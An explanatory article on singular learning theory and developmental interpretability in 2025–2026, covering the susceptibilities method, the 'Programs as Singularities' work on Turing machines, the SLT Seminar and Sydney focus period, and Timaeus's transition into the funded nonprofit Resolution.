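Vanessa Kosoy posted a longer assessment under the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, as part of LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2023. She valued devinterp as one of the few alignment agendas that try to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful and seemingly suitable mathematical tool. She also praised its balance of theory and experiment and thought it could connect theoretical and empirical work in the field.

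Kosoy's first reservation was about priorities. She wanted the research to centre on generalisation because alignment methods have to generalise correctly from limited data, and researchers need to know what conditions would guarantee this, or at least rule out catastrophic failures. She also suggested that a sufficiently universal theory might help specify how to infer human values, since people's behaviour also comes from a learning process. Timaeus had already moved some way in this direction. In February 2024 it announced research on how a model's predictions change when its inputs differ from the training data. That October, Hoogland described devinterp to Filan as only one part of applying SLT to alignment.

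Kosoy's other reservation was that the theory did not yet explain what makes neural networks special or how Bayesian learning relates to SGD. Ideal Bayesian learning takes too much computation to do exactly, so she suggested starting with practical algorithms that sample from the posterior and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long they take to settle, much as λ controls how much data a learner needs. If SLT could explain both, she wrote, it would become "the theory for understanding deep learning".

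The toy model shows why the link to SGD matters. With 1,000 data points, the posterior already gave the hexagon more weight than the pentagon, yet Chen and colleagues never saw a network trained on that many points move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggested that the move might happen with a low probability at each step, but the free energy formula can't be used to calculate that probability.

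## The SLT Seminar and the move to Resolution, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, people could also follow this research through a weekly series called the SLT Seminar. Its mailing list page, Singular Learning Theory Seminar, describes an audience of graduate students, faculty and guests from industry. Sessions include paper presentations, invited talks, introductory lectures and research updates on SLT and the wider science of deep learning. Anyone can join the list and read its messages, but only the owners and managers can post.

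Neither the mailing list page nor Timaeus's list of recordings names the organisers. No public page says whether the seminar meets on the DevInterp Discord or announces its talks there. The descriptions of the recordings introduce the speakers as coming "from Timaeus" to talk "to us", which is weak evidence that someone outside Timaeus ran the series.

Metauni's older seminar was still running. Metauni listed a 90-minute SLT session with Murfet for 8 May 2025, the only session left on its schedule. It had moved the AI safety reading group and most of the other sessions to a list headed "What's off".

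Timaeus lists three recordings from the SLT Seminar in 2025: Garrett Baker on susceptibilities (28 May), Murfet on programs as singularities (5 July) and Hoogland on SLT and AI safety (28 July). These may be the dates the videos went online, because the same list gives 10 November for a talk that Hoogland gave in September. The September talk has the same title as his seminar talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, and its summary gives an idea of the argument. Hoogland compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers had to understand scientifically to prevent disasters, and applied SLT to interpretability and alignment.

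Baker and Murfet presented new papers that deal with a limitation of the LLC, which measures how complex a whole solution is but not how it works inside.

### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal structure of neural networks by making a small change in the data and measuring the response of one component, such as an attention head. Physicists study materials in the same way, by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response.

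First they replace a small fraction h of the data distribution with data from another source, such as computer code. Then they choose a quantity φ to observe. For an attention head, φ is the rise in the loss when only that head's weights vary and all the others stay fixed. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by a constant t that sets how strongly the data count. It equals

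χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

The formula follows from the posterior, which weights each parameter setting by e^(−t × loss). Adding a little of the new data multiplies that weight by e^(−thΔL), so settings with a high ΔL lose weight. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. The formula uses only the original posterior, so it doesn't require retraining the network on the new data.

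In the earlier one-parameter example, the covariance formula gives the same χ as direct differentiation. Suppose the loss is w² on the original data and 2w² on the new data, so the mixture has a loss of (1 + h)w². If φ = w², its average is 1/(2t(1 + h)), whose derivative at h = 0 is −1/(2t). Dividing by t gives χ = −1/(2t²). In the covariance formula, φ and ΔL are both w², so χ is minus the variance of w², which is also −1/(2t²).

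Baker and colleagues also calculated susceptibilities for single tokens, by asking what happens when a particular token becomes slightly more common after a particular context. They subtracted each head's average and interpreted the sign of what was left:

- A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the network overall also tend to make this token less likely. The head probably helps to predict the token, which they call expression.
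- A positive value means that the same kind of change tends to make the token more likely. The head was probably holding the token back, which they call suppression.

They tested the method on a small language model with the same design as the one in the 2024 study of developmental stages. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and made a table for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns of variation in a table, gave three interpretable components.

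| Component | Share of variation (first layer, second layer) | Pattern in the text | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3%, 99.1% | Where words begin and end | All heads, in much the same way |
| 2 | 1.8%, 0.4% | Sequences that repeat earlier text, as opposed to word endings | The induction circuit, as opposed to all the other heads |
| 3 | 0.7%, 0.1% | Closing brackets | Some of the heads that match brackets |

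The second component is the best evidence for the method. The induction circuit consists of two induction heads and three first-layer heads that supply them with information. Wang and colleagues had already identified these heads in their 2024 work on the refined LLC. Baker and colleagues recovered the same five from the susceptibilities alone, and did so again in all three other networks they trained from different random starting points. The circuit tends to express repeated sequences, while the remaining heads suppress them.

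However, they knew which circuit to look for. The component that reveals it explains less than 2% of the variation in either layer, and someone studying an unfamiliar network would have to choose which of many small components to examine. The third component was already harder to interpret, since only three of its five positive heads were known to match brackets.

The susceptibilities hardly correlated with the loss on each token or with the damage from switching off a head, so they add information to those simpler measures. Baker and colleagues considered the sampling the main weakness. They use the same kind of random walk as LLC estimates do, and they don't fully understand how its settings affect the results. Each component also needs its own walk, so large models take a lot of compute.

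Wang and colleagues later used these measurements to map tokens in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). They gave each token 16 coordinates, one for its susceptibility in each head, and projected them onto a plane. The tokens formed a long shape, which the researchers called the rainbow serpent, with different kinds of token in different parts of it.

Wang and Murfet then used susceptibilities to change a network's development. In *Patterning* (2026), they reweighted training examples according to the second principal component, which made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the data and the predicted structure changed. In a separate task on balancing parentheses, they steered training towards one of two algorithms by targeting the algorithms' LLCs. Their reasoning assumes that SGD finds the solutions the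 Bayesian posterior favours, the same unproven link that Kosoy had pointed out.

These language model experiments used small networks. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues wrote in *Towards Spectroscopy* that the earlier papers had established the method for "very small language models". By November, researchers were working on *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026).

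### How a program becomes a singularity

In his July talk, Murfet discussed the more basic question of why the geometry around a solution should reflect the algorithm inside it. Murfet and Troiani (2025) studied this question in *Programs as Singularities* for Turing machines, which are much easier to analyse than neural networks. They revised the paper in September 2026.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape of symbols, an internal state and a table of rules. For each combination of symbol and state, a rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other by reading that machine's rules from a description tape. These rules are discrete, so a rule can't change by a small amount and there is no loss landscape to study.

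Murfet and Troiani made the space of machines continuous by allowing reading errors. Each entry on the description tape becomes a set of probabilities, such as 99% "accept" and 1% "reject", and the universal machine samples from them each time it reads the entry. An ordinary Turing machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The probabilities can serve as parameters, like the weights of a neural network.

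The learning problem is to infer a machine from examples of inputs and correct yes-or-no answers. A noisy machine gives the wrong answer on a given input with probability p. Murfet and Troiani include a small fixed chance of error in both the data and the model, so the excess loss near a correct machine behaves like the average of p² over the inputs. A correct machine has p = 0, and a small change w in its parameters raises p at most in proportion to w. The excess loss therefore grows at most like w², so its slope at the correct machine is zero, and the machine is a critical point of a smooth function. Without the fixed chance of error, the loss would be roughly proportional to p and would usually have a nonzero slope at the correct machine.

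The shape of the loss around this point depends on which reading errors matter. For each possible misreading i, Murfet and Troiani define an influence function, gᵢ(x), which counts the ways that a single misreading of that kind can turn the right answer on input x into a wrong one. For small changes,

p ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + …

If a misreading makes no difference on any input, the loss is flat to second order in that direction. It is also flat in some direction if two misreadings always have proportional effects. Murfet and Troiani argue that the flat directions and the correlations come from how the program works.

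One of their examples is a machine that accepts strings containing at least one A. It starts in the state "reject". When it reads a B, it moves right, and when it reads an A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. The noisy version has 30 parameters, one for each possible misreading. Murfet and Troiani ran it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters made of As and Bs. Six of the 30 misreadings can change an answer on their own. Four of these affect the machine's next state, two affect how it moves after reading a B, and none affect the symbol it writes.

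The effect of misreading the rule for accepting an A depends on when it happens. If the input is A and the machine misreads the rule on the first step, it stays on the A and can read the rule correctly on the second. If the input is BA, the machine reaches the A only on the last step, so the same misreading produces a wrong answer.

This kind of error correction lowers λ. Suppose only the other 24 misreadings can happen. A wrong answer then requires at least two of them. If each has a probability of at most s, p is at most a constant times s², and the excess loss is at most a constant times s⁴. All settings with s up to about ε^(1/4) are therefore within a tolerance of ε. Their volume is about ε^(24/4), or ε⁶, so λ is at most 6, compared with 12 for a regular model with 24 parameters.

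Two programs can therefore give identical answers but have different values of λ. With enough data, a Bayesian learner still favours the one with the lower value. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism.

They treat λ as a starting point, because lower-order terms in the free energy may matter a great deal for programs. The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine and on how many steps it runs. Nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure, so they have to argue from examples. Their theorems are about Turing machines and don't establish that a neural network's geometry reflects its algorithms in the same way. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as those on susceptibilities.

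### The focus period in Sydney

Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised a longer programme for mathematicians from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* lists 30 sessions. The organisers said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to the field but had no clear way in, and they hoped to work out guiding questions with experts in AI.

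Several sessions followed on from the SLT Seminar. Will Troiani spoke on programs as singularities, and Andy Gordon gave two informal talks on susceptibilities. Chris Elliott presented work on SLT for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Edmund Lau, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, spoke about data compression and took questions on AI safety research.

Two other talks were about gaps in the theory. Rohan Hitchcock wrote in the abstract that random-walk samplers seem to measure the local geometry of very large networks, but that the theoretical reasons are poorly understood. This gap affects both LLC estimates and susceptibilities. Simon Pepin Lehalleur planned to discuss how the computational structure behind the data appears in the geometry, which SLT alone does not explain.

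Much of the programme covered other subjects. Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent, and Cole Wyeth on related theories of prediction. Kosoy gave seven talks, mostly on learning theory and the theory of agents. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about mechanistic interpretability, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser discussed ways to verify the output of language models.

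The institute's page links to YouTube recordings for only three entries, none of them SLT sessions: Hutter's lectures, a question session with Hutter and Wyeth, and a talk by Peter Bartlett on why large training steps can help.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

In April 2026 Timaeus was still hiring under its own name, for three research scientists and an engineer, and did not require in-depth knowledge of SLT. Two months later its founders and researchers started a nonprofit called Sequent with staff from the UK AI Security Institute. The founding team was Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute. Sequent's research directors report to Irving, who had been the institute's chief scientist.

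After two weeks, the founders renamed their startup Resolution because they discovered that a friend had recently launched a formal verification startup called Sequent. The new name refers to a method of proof in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the technique behind Watanabe's main theorem.

Besides SLT, Resolution's launch post mentions game theory, other kinds of learning theory and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check). The founders expect these subjects to complement each other. SLT might identify when and how to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for, and scalable oversight might help with that. They plan to automate much of the research, and they accept that all of their lines of research could fail.

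They had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded them $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. By comparison, Timaeus had about $2.5 million for all of 2025.

The move may make it harder for newcomers to get supervision. Timaeus's researchers had supervised beginners on the Discord, but Resolution intends to hire experienced researchers and does "not currently plan to recruit or develop" people who still need substantial mentorship. Its founders acknowledged that this could reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, and said they were talking to organisations that focus on training. The grant also includes a small budget for outside research and for community infrastructure that Resolution depends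 on. This budget could cover a server or a seminar, but Resolution has not named any recipients.

### What newcomers can join or watch

Resolution's posts about its launch, new name and grant don't mention the DevInterp Discord, devinterp.com or the SLT Seminar. No one has publicly announced that any of the three has closed. The Timaeus name remained in use for a while, and one Timaeus researcher was still publishing models on the organization's Hugging Face account in July 2026.

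The most recent evidence for each option varies in age, so newcomers should check that an older one is still active.

| Option | How to take part | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DevInterp Discord | Invitation link | Timaeus invited readers in February 2025; a 2026 directory lists an active "SLT & AI Safety" server that may be the same one |
| SLT Seminar | Open mailing list | A recording dated July 2025 |
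| Metauni's SLT seminar | Roblox and metauni's own Discord | A session scheduled for May 2025 |
| Fields Institute seminar | Free choice of talks on Zoom after registration | A programme for 2026–27 |

The last of these is the safest choice for live talks. The Fields Institute's *2026-2027 Mathematical AI Seminar* covers much more than SLT, but its speakers include Elliott, now at Resolution, as well as Kosoy, Zach Furman and Vinayak Pathak, who co-wrote the susceptibilities paper.

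People can watch the recordings whether or not a group still meets. Someone new to the subject could start with the dialogue that *Learn about SLT* recommends as a first introduction, then watch the conference lectures and Baker's and Murfet's seminar talks. The community's site, Developmental Interpretability (devinterp.com), lists research papers from August 2023 to January 2026.
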